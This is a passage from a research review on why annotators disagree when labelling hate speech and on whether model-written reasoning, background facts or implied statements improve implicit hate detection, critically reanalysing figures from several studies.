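Two annotators can disagree about what a post means (the interpretive step), or agree on its meaning and disagree about how bad it is (the evaluative step). More context might settle a disagreement about meaning, but not one about how bad the post is.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in HateXplain reflects a second valid reading rather than error. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the crowdworkers were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", and none chose "normal". If workers had chosen the three labels at random and equally often, only a quarter of disputed posts would have fallen into this group. Disagreement was also most common for posts with the majority label "offensive" (68%, against 51% for "hate speech" and 36% for "normal").

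The highlighted words help check whether carelessness caused these splits. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of workers by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number marked by at least one of them. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label. Careless workers would presumably have marked different words, so the team infers that workers saw the same evidence but disagreed about where offence becomes hate.

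The overlap is good evidence that workers were careful but weaker evidence that they understood the posts in the same way. Many HateXplain posts contain slurs, which almost anyone would mark. The two labels also differ in more than severity. Eilertsen and colleagues, for example, define offensive language as rude or aggressive and hate speech as targeting people for their social identity. Two workers could find a post equally vile but disagree about its meaning, with one reading it as an attack on a group and the other as an attack on one person.

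The other 57% of disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal" and at least one for something worse. The workers may have seen different meanings in these posts or applied different thresholds to the same meaning, and the labels don't show which. Severity probably explains a good deal of the disagreement overall, but the 42.6% figure doesn't measure its share.

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they expect to reduce disagreement at the boundary. Whether it did would depend on how researchers measured disagreement. With five options, annotators would probably choose exactly the same answer less often, but a statistic that treats a 3 and a 4 as nearly the same could show an improvement.

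Annotators can also disagree when they choose the same label. *Disagreeing Rationales* examines cases in which they highlight different words. Researchers usually combine the highlights by keeping each word that at least half of the annotators marked. Suppose three people call the cotton joke offensive, and one marks "dark", another "picks" and the third "cotton". The combined highlight is empty because only one person marked each word.

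### Beliefs, group membership and background knowledge

If disagreement is informative, ratings should vary systematically with who the annotators are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found this pattern in two online studies. Conservative annotators, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely than others to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

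This supports the third premise but complicates the conclusion. If someone considers an anti-Black post harmless because they hold racist beliefs, their answer is useful to a researcher who studies prejudice, but a platform that prohibits racism has no obvious reason to count it when deciding whether the post is hateful.

Demographic groups explain less of the disagreement between annotators than one might expect. *Who and What?* (2026) found only two annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three splits of its data: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post, and whether they wanted it removed. Both are so close to the toxicity rating that they hardly explain it. But *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked polarised ratings to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tested, and also found gender to be a consistent cause. Both results could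 be correct, since ethnicity can divide people sharply over some posts without predicting well how a particular person will rate most of them.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how outsiders and members of the targeted group rated posts, and found that the difference depended on the group. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people, but they gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

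Members of a group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to label posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Alpha never exceeded 0.33 on any question. Not knowing who wrote the posts probably isn't the full explanation, because alpha for whether to report the post as hate speech was still only 0.17 to 0.20 when annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through organisations for AI researchers, and the posts contained open slurs, so the figures may not apply to implicit hate.

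One post said that women ("b\*tches") "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. If the reference was intended, the second annotator missed the meaning without being careless. This kind of disagreement falls between an error and a second valid reading. It is easier to resolve than most because someone can explain the reference. Many of the disagreements over cultural allusions in *ParsHate* were probably similar.

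Researchers who want to preserve disagreement still have to decide whose labels to include. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, kept every annotator's labels for 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They expected people to agree about explicit insults but to differ over jokes, religious rules on women's dress and statements about the roles of men and women. Their first pilot was open to anyone living in the relevant country, and some participants' labels "diverged markedly" from the rest. They then required annotators to be citizens who were born in the country and still lived there. This requirement makes sense if the aim is to record how a community judges sexism, but it also removed some of the disagreement before the main annotation began.

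### The case for one enforced standard

The fourth premise depends on what the dataset is for. A platform must either keep or remove a post, and two users who post the same message can fairly expect the same decision. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should choose between two approaches before they start.

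In **descriptive annotation**, researchers ask annotators for their own views, as in a survey. They treat disagreement as a finding, although they still can't easily tell a sincere difference from a mistake. In **prescriptive annotation**, researchers ask all annotators to apply one view, set out in the guidelines. They treat disagreement as a problem to correct, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear.

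Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

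Expected chance agreement works out from the figures to between 0.67 and 0.71 in every group, so how often people used each label does not explain the higher kappa. A short definition did not increase agreement. People who received one seem to have relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same tweets as people asked for a personal opinion.

Much of the disagreement disappeared when annotators knew exactly which standard to apply, which seriously challenges the view that most disagreement about hate speech is irreducible. But the higher agreement doesn't show that the standard was right or that the annotators had changed their minds, because they had been told to set their own views aside. The published results also don't separate implicit posts from explicit ones. Guidelines can settle how severe an insult must be to count as hateful, but when a comment is ambiguous,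 they can't reveal what its writer meant and can at most tell annotators what to do when they are unsure.

People can also read a written standard and object to it. But someone has to decide whose view it will express, and no set of guidelines covers every case. Facebook's ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Datasets also seldom record which guideline led to a label, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which proposes that annotators note it for every item. This would preserve part of the evaluative step and show whether two annotators who disagreed had applied different rules or the same rule differently.

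The descriptive approach needs far more annotators than most datasets have. Suppose 30% of readers would find a post hateful. Three randomly chosen annotators would all call it not hateful about 34% of the time, and at least two would call it hateful about 22% of the time. A two-to-one split is therefore very little evidence of how readers in general would judge the post. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative sample of opinion would take dozens or even hundreds of people per post. One study in *Annotators with Attitudes* had 641 people, but they rated only 15 posts.

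Training classifiers on the answers that a majority vote discards has also brought little improvement so far. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the outputs. Its accuracy on disputed posts was 54.5%, against 57.9% for the classifier trained on majority labels. However, its average confidence in its mistakes at the boundary between hate and offence was lower, at 0.50 instead of 0.71. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiments, training on the share of annotators who chose each label brought predictions closer to the annotators' answers on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither this method nor predicting each annotator's answer separately could reliably identify which comments people would dispute.

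*Disagreeing Rationales* reports somewhat better results for HateXplain. Training one of its classifiers on vote proportions and graded highlights reduced the distance between its predictions and the annotators' votes from 0.180 to 0.118 (zero is a perfect match). Accuracy against the majority label fell from 69.6% to 68.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so this small drop may be due to chance.

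The two approaches conflict more over how to use annotators' answers than over whether to keep them. A platform can enforce one label and still keep the individual answers, which take no extra work to collect and show which posts its guidelines handle badly. It is a mistake to collect answers under a vague definition and then treat the majority view as an agreed standard. Röttger and colleagues think most existing datasets have this problem.

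### Asking about the text instead of "hate speech"

Assimakopoulos and colleagues propose that annotators should not decide whether a comment is hate speech. They argue that discrimination forms a continuum, from unintentionally offensive remarks to deliberate insults, incitement of hatred and finally incitement of violence, and that people disagree about where on it hate speech begins. Maltese law regulates only incitement, but many people also call insults "hate speech".

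Their annotators instead say whether a comment's attitude is positive, negative or neutral, whether it targets a group or an individual, and how it expresses the attitude. If the comment makes a suggestion, they also say whether it calls for violence. The researchers then apply a rule that labels a comment hate speech if it is negative, targets a minority or one of its members, and contains a suggestion or a threat. Anyone who prefers a broader definition can change the rule and reuse the answers.

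In a pilot, 12 people labelled 15 comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in Maltese criminal law, and another 12 answered the new questions about the same comments. Agreement on the verdict was 76.8% in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, and a Randolph's kappa of 0.48 and 0.58. They seem to have swapped the two statistics, because Randolph's kappa assumes 50% chance agreement when there are two labels, which gives (0.768 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 and (0.846 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.69. Fleiss' kappa would then be 0.48 for the first group and 0.58 for the second.

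The improvement is promising, but with only 15 comments, two that went from an even split to unanimity would account for nearly all of it. Part of the gain may also come from the rule itself, because the second group no longer had to apply a legal definition; the researchers did so for them, in the same way every time. Such a rule is a sensible way to handle disagreement over severity, provided that users of the data can see it.

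The new scheme helps less with disagreement over meaning. The second group agreed fairly well about attitudes and targets but much less about how a comment expressed its attitude, which the annotators attributed to inexperience. Some also admitted being tempted to call a comment negative when they disagreed with it. The scheme also begins by asking whether the attitude is positive, negative or neutral, which a reader can't tell from the comment about the Nigerian mother.

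## Whether supplying the missing steps improves detection

Classifiers trained on written-out reasoning have usually detected hate slightly better than those trained on labels alone, but it is much less clear that the reasoning causes the improvement. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that it does.

1. Annotators record what a message implies but skip the steps that lead there.
2. The language models that researchers train on these annotations lack the social knowledge to restore the steps.
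3. A model trained on implied statements therefore learns little about how to reach them.
4. If the training data spell out the steps, the model will learn from them and detect hate better.

The first is true of many messages, including the cotton joke. The second was plausible for the small models of 2023 but is less so for today's large ones. The other two need experiments.

### Two ways to write the steps

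Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write the missing steps, then trained much smaller models on the results. They used two prompts. The free prompt contained only the post and an instruction to decide whether it was offensive and explain why, step by step. The guided prompt also included the target group and the implied statement from the dataset, with an instruction to explain how the post led to that statement. Harmless posts have no implied statement, so the researchers always used the free prompt for them.

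A free explanation of the cotton joke could end with any reason for offence, while a guided one had to end with "black folks are slaves". The guidance keeps explanations close to what annotators wrote, but it also forces GPT-3.5 to justify implied statements even when they interpret the post poorly.

The team generated four explanations per post for the Social Bias Inference Corpus and eight for the Implicit Hate Corpus. It then asked GPT-3.5 to label each post based on the post and each explanation. If the answer matched the dataset's label, the small model learned to produce the label followed by the explanation. Otherwise, the team dropped the explanation and the small model learned to produce only the label.

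### The results of 2023

The table gives the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, one of the small models, after four kinds of training. The last two rows show its accuracy on a dataset it had not seen, after training on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. DynaHate is a collection of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

| Test data | Labels only | Labels and human statements | Free explanations | Guided explanations |
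|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 81.7% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| HateXplain | 64.4% | 68.8% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| DynaHate | 64.4% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 70.0% |

These are old scores for small models, so the differences between columns matter more than the scores themselves. On the first two datasets, all five models tested scored higher with either kind of explanation than with the human statements, by an average of 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

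None of these tests measures detection of implicit hate separately. Yang and colleagues merged explicit and implicit hate into one category for the Implicit Hate Corpus, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus does not separate them. Some of the gain may therefore come from openly hateful posts that take little reasoning to understand.

Flan-T5 produced its label before its explanation, so it did not use the explanation to reach the label. If the explanations helped, they did so by changing what the model learned in training.

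Part of the improvement was a greater readiness to call posts hateful. Accuracy treats missed hate and false alarms alike, but combining it with the F1 score separates them. If a is the accuracy and F is the F1 score, the share of all test posts that a model correctly flags is

F(1 − a) / 2(1 − F)

On DynaHate, this share works out to 36% for the model trained on human statements, 48% for the one trained on free explanations and 45% for the one trained on guided explanations. The number of hateful posts is the same for all three models, so the rest of the change in accuracy must come from false alarms. Out of every 100 posts, the model trained on free explanations caught about 12 more hateful ones than the model trained on human statements, but also wrongly flagged eight or nine more harmless ones. The model trained on guided explanations caught about nine more and wrongly flagged about three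 more.

The published mistakes fit this pattern. After training on either kind of explanation, Flan-T5 marked a mild joke about Alzheimer's disease as offensive, contradicting the dataset's label. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to increased sensitivity to potentially harmful terms.

When GPT-3.5 had to reason without any training on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, its accuracy on that dataset fell from 80.1% to 73.5%. By the same calculation, it caught about five more offensive posts in every 100 but wrongly flagged about 12 more harmless ones. A prompt that asks a model to explain why a post is offensive may encourage it to find something offensive. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, reasoning made almost no difference (73.6% without it and 74.0% with it).

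### What else could explain the gain

The explanations differed from the human statements in the steps they contained, but they were also longer, there were several for each post, and a much larger model wrote them. The table lists four possible sources of the gain and a comparison that would test each one.

| Possible source | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The connecting steps | Full explanations against the same background facts in an unconnected list |
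| More text and more training | Explanations of equal length and number, taken from other posts with the same label |
| The larger model's knowledge | Steps written by GPT-3.5 against steps written by the small model itself |
| Readiness to flag posts | The same models, adjusted so that each flags the same share of posts |

If explanations borrowed from other posts improved detection as much as the correct ones, the reasoning could not be the cause. Extra training is a serious alternative cause. If each explanation counted as a separate example, Flan-T5 was trained on many posts four times as often as it would have been with labels alone, over the same ten passes through the data.

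The filter also complicates the argument. When GPT-3.5 reasoned freely, it mislabelled about a quarter of the test posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. If it did equally badly on the training posts, the team dropped about a quarter of the free explanations. The posts they explained were probably among the hardest to interpret, so the small model received the least help with the posts that left the most reasoning unstated. The filter also kept faulty explanations that happened to end in the right label, which were common in the Italian experiments on misogyny.

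Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the small models' explanations of 50 offensive posts that every method had labelled correctly. GPT-4 scored each explanation from 1 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Both kinds of step-by-step explanation scored higher than the output of the model trained on human statements, but a five-word statement was unlikely to score well on depth or detail. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to give longer text higher scores, and they did not ask people to check the grades.

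Some of the explanations the team presents as successes contain false statements. One post misspells the name of the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who died in 1900. After one kind of training, Flan-T5 described him as a figure known for his role in the Holocaust, and after the other, as a prominent figure in the American Revolution. In another post, a man says he never had too many women until he became a white nationalist. The explanation reverses this and blames his lack of women on his beliefs. The model correctly predicted the stored label, "offensive", for both posts.

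Its explanation of the Anne Frank joke is better because it adds that the joke trivialises the Holocaust, the evaluative step missing from the human annotations.

### Training on implied statements alone

If the missing steps are essential, implied statements without them should help detection very little. Masud and colleagues wrote their implied meanings for FiADD, a method that also gives extra weight to messages near the boundary between two labels. They tested a version without the implied meanings, so the two versions can be compared directly.

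On the Implicit Hate Corpus, adding implied meanings to FiADD raised BERT's best F1 score for implicit hate over three training runs, but not its average. The headline results, which use the best run, are 0.558 with ordinary training, 0.561 with FiADD but no implied meanings, and 0.576 with FiADD and implied meanings. The corresponding averages are 0.549, 0.558 and 0.554.

Masud and colleagues tested two language models on three datasets. Adding the implied meanings lowered the average F1 score for implicit hate in five of the six combinations, always by less than one percentage point. Scores varied far more between runs of the same method than between methods. On the Gab posts, three runs of BERT with the implied meanings scored 0.13, 0.02 and 0.07. These results provide no evidence that the implied meanings helped.

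Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, found a clearer benefit when they tested models on unfamiliar datasets. Their method, ImpSH, compares each hateful post with its implied statement and with a similar post that has the opposite label. The penalty during training is

max(0, d(post, statement) − d(post, rival) + margin)

where d is the distance between the model's representations of two texts. Suppose the post is 0.3 from its implied statement and 0.4 from the rival, and the margin is 0.2. The penalty is 0.1, and training reduces it by moving the post towards the statement or away from the rival. For harmless posts, a copy with some words replaced by synonyms takes the place of the implied statement.

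The control, AugSH, uses such copies for hateful posts too, so the two methods differ only in whether the training data includes implied statements. The table averages the published F1 scores for two language models, each trained once on the Implicit Hate Corpus and once on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

| Training method | Average F1 on unfamiliar datasets | Average F1 on the training dataset |
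|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.9 | 80.5 |
| AugSH (synonym copies) | 58.3 | 80.4 |
| ImpSH (implied statements) | 61.4 | 80.8 |
| SharedCon (no implied statements) | 61.1 | 81.0 |

The implied statements added about three points on unfamiliar datasets and almost nothing on familiar ones, possibly because they express the accusation without the slang and topics specific to one dataset. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 6.8, and Muhamad and Sari call their gains over earlier methods modest and inconsistent.

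SharedCon, an earlier method that groups posts with the same label and similar meanings, did almost as well without any implied statements. So implied statements can help a model handle new data, but they are not the only way to do so.

These results also complicate the third step of Yang and colleagues' argument. In their 2023 experiment, training on human statements raised accuracy on DynaHate by only 0.4 points. ImpSH used the same kind of statement, still without the missing steps, and beat its control on DynaHate by 1.4 to 6.0 points in three of four comparisons. The 2023 gain may therefore have been small as much because of how the model learned from the statements as because the statements omitted the steps.

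### Adding facts instead of reasoning

If models lack background knowledge, researchers could supply the facts and leave the models to make the connections. ElSherief and colleagues tried this on the Implicit Hate Corpus with Wikidata, a database of facts about people, places and things, and ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations between concepts. Neither improved detection. Masud and colleagues attribute such failures to facts that aren't directly connected to what the message implies. For instance, an encyclopedia entry on cotton could describe the plant without mentioning slavery.

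Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, repeated the test with a different classifier and added a new source, background information that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about each whole post. Their prompt did not mention hate speech, so that Gemini would be less likely to give away the label. The table shows average F1 scores from ten runs on the Implicit Hate Corpus.

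| Added information | Hate or not hate | Six types of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia summaries of named people and things | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| ConceptNet associations | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Background written by Gemini | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Background information from Gemini helped more than information from either database, though it beat ConceptNet by only one point on the first task. The gain may not come from better facts, because Gemini was also prompted for implicit meanings and rhetorical devices and so supplied some of the interpretation.

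The method of adding the background mattered as much as its source. The classifier reached 0.75 only when it represented the post and the background separately. When Gemini rewrote the post to include the background, the classifier scored 0.71, slightly worse than with no background.

The background also caused new mistakes. The classifier missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without the background, and flagged 187 harmless posts that it had not flagged before. One of these harmless posts warned about what becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, does to a person's life. Gemini's background associated groypers with hateful ideologies, and the classifier then treated the warning as hate.

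### Interpreting a message before judging it

A model can also write down what a message implies and then use this interpretation to choose a label. In *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) compared this with asking for an explanation and a label together. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, a language model without further training had an F1 score of 0.593 when it answered directly, 0.572 when it reasoned towards an answer, and 0.615 when it received a separate interpretation first.

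The separate interpretation supplies the message's meaning and leaves the model to judge whether it is hateful. That may be why it worked better, since reasoning towards a verdict can lead a model to one that the message doesn't support. But the differences are small and could also come from the wording of the prompts. Interpretations also helped trained classifiers, raising BERT's score from 0.683 to 0.709 and RoBERTa's from 0.733 to 0.742.

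Lee and colleagues also compared human-written and model-written interpretations on tweets labelled as implicit hate. The figures are the share of tweets that the model then called hateful.

| What the model received | Share called hateful |
|---|---|
| Tweet and human implied statement | 98% |
| Human implied statement alone | 98% |
| Tweet and model-written interpretation | 88% |
| Model-written interpretation alone | 78% |

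The tweet itself added nothing once the model had the human statement. People may write far better interpretations, but the annotators also knew that the tweets were labelled hateful, which the model that wrote the other interpretations did not, so their statements may simply reveal the label. The test also contained no harmless tweets, so a model that called everything hateful would have scored 100%.

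Human statements are problematic evidence that the missing steps help, because a statement such as "muslims are violent" is openly hateful, and a classifier that reads it no longer has to detect implicit hate. The small models in Yang and colleagues' experiments did not receive these statements at test time, so their scores do not have this particular flaw.

### Explanations from newer models

More recent work has trained somewhat larger models to explain their labels. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and a version of T5 with 3 billion. It trained both models first on an existing collection of toxic posts with machine-written explanations, then on up to 256 posts per label from each new dataset.

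Next, each model wrote an explanation for the correct label of every post and one for each wrong label. It was then trained to prefer the explanations for the correct labels. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those of the same models trained on labels alone, using all the training data.

| Task | Llama, explanations | Llama, labels only | T5, explanations | T5, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
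| HateXplain: hate speech, offensive or normal | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus: explicit, implicit or not hate | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus: six types of implicit hate | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The models trained on explanations did better only at classifying posts as explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate. They used only 7% of the training data for that task, but they also benefited from the earlier collection, and their sample contained equal numbers of each label. Explicit hate makes up only about 5% of the corpus, and this F1 score gives all three labels equal weight, so a balanced sample could have helped considerably. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same posts in the same way, but without explanations.

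A second experiment suggests that it matters which model writes the explanations. T5 was trained on 128 posts per label, and then on 128 more with explanations by Llama. It scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.61 on the three tasks, better than when it was trained on 256 posts per label without Llama's explanations. Llama did not benefit in the same way from T5's explanations. Since the number of posts was the same, this is some evidence that a stronger model's explanations transfer knowledge, but it does not show whether that knowledge lies in the reasoning steps.

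The models can write a plausible case for a wrong label, which is useful for training but worrying for moderation. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each explanation was consistent with the label the model had chosen, and more than 96% were. But the models often chose the wrong label, so most of their mistakes must have come with an explanation that supported them. A moderator could not detect these errors just by checking that the explanation matched the label.

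Larger models that received only instructions and definitions did not do better. GPT-5-chat, for example, scored 0.56, 0.51 and 0.58 on the same tasks. It is a 2025 model, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The scores also measure agreement with the stored labels, some of which are doubtful. Lee and colleagues looked at cases where their model disagreed with the stored label and often could not decide which was right.

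### When a model does the annotating

Having a model write the missing steps is far cheaper than paying people to do so. Yang and colleagues spent about $40 on each of their two methods. Masud and colleagues suggest that models could draft implied meanings for people to correct, and *ToxiREX* already uses GPT-4o to annotate its training data. Errors in the models' annotations could lead to false findings about hate speech.

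In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this risk for labels. They had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks, three of which concern hate speech. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with the models' labels. One such hypothesis might be that tweets that mention a certain topic contain more implicit hate than others.

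The team counted three kinds of wrong conclusion, taking the result from human labels as correct. With GPT-4o, the most reliable model in the study, the test found a difference in 26% of cases where there was none. Where there was a difference, the test missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The overall risk gives equal weight to the two situations:

(0.26 + 0.32 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.31

For the smallest models, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 50%. More accurate labels generally reduced this risk, but some tasks led to many wrong conclusions even when accuracy was high. This can happen when a model's mistakes are concentrated in one of the groups being compared. If a model flagged harmless posts mainly when they mentioned immigrants, a researcher could wrongly conclude that posts about immigrants are more hateful.

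Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so their test provides little evidence about the ambiguous messages common in implicit hate datasets. They found that using only 100 human labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added uncorrected model labels. With so few labels, however, the analysis still missed many real differences.

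Their study did not cover written explanations, which are harder to check than labels because two different explanations can both be right. Comparing the final label with the stored one, as Yang and colleagues did, would not have caught the false claims about Nietzsche. People would have to read a sample of the explanations and check the facts and whether each step follows from the one before.
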